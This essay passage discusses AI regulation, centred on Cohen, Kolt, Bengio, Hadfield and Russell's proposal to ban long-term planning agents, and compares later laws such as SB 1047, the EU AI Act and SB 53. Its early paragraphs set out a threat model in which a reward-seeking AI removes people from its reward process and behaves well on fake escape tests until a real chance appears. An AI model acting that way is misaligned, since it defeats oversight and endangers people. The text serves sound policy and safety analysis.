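If developers won't choose short-sighted AI, governments could require it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

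The main concern is an AI that tries to maximise its reward and knows that people may someday withhold it. Such an AI has a strong incentive to remove people from the reward process if it gets the chance. Other long-term planners have the same incentive, since people could interfere with almost any goal.

They also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. Giving a very capable AI a real chance to escape would be reckless, because it might succeed. If the chance were fake, an AI that saw through the test would behave well until it got a real one. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a trick might work on every system for years, and hundreds of papers might report its success, without providing any evidence about how the first AI able to recognise it would behave.

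In the same interview, Cohen explained how a ban might work. Lawmakers would write the definition into law and decide which systems were too capable using estimates of the computing power and training needed for dangerous abilities. He thinks systems that only imitate people would not act in radically superhuman ways, so they could be exempt. Governments could restrict other countries' access to computing hardware or agree on similar rules by treaty. They could relax the ban once scientists knew how to make the banned agents safe.

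Cohen accepts that the rule would also ban some harmless systems, and that nobody can yet specify exactly which systems are dangerous. Computing power is a particularly rough guide to danger, because it doesn't show what a system is trying to do or how far ahead it plans. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that regulators should look instead at the sequences of actions an agent can carry out on its own.

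The definition also has a gap, because it covers algorithms "designed" to plan over long periods, but an AI could pick up long-term aims from training on long tasks without anyone designing it to have them. In the forest example, no agent in the chain cares about the timber in year 100, so the chain seems to fall outside the definition even though it would carry out a century-long plan. I think the law should allow such a chain, because people can stop the plan by changing their approvals. But an inspector who saw only the agents' behaviour might not be able to tell it from the systems the ban is meant to stop.

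Cohen also described academic opinion as deeply divided. Some researchers dismiss the argument as speculation, and others say they worry more about different harms, which he thinks doesn't answer the argument. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues have since proposed an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

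The best-known AI laws and bills since the article appeared haven't adopted its proposal. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt with AI that might cause mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars of damage, and Cohen said it was not really about loss of control. The European Union's AI Act, which became law that year, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, from 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. Neither law bans AIs based on how far ahead they plan. In August 2026, *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper, still described a lack of regulatory systems for the risks of AI agents.
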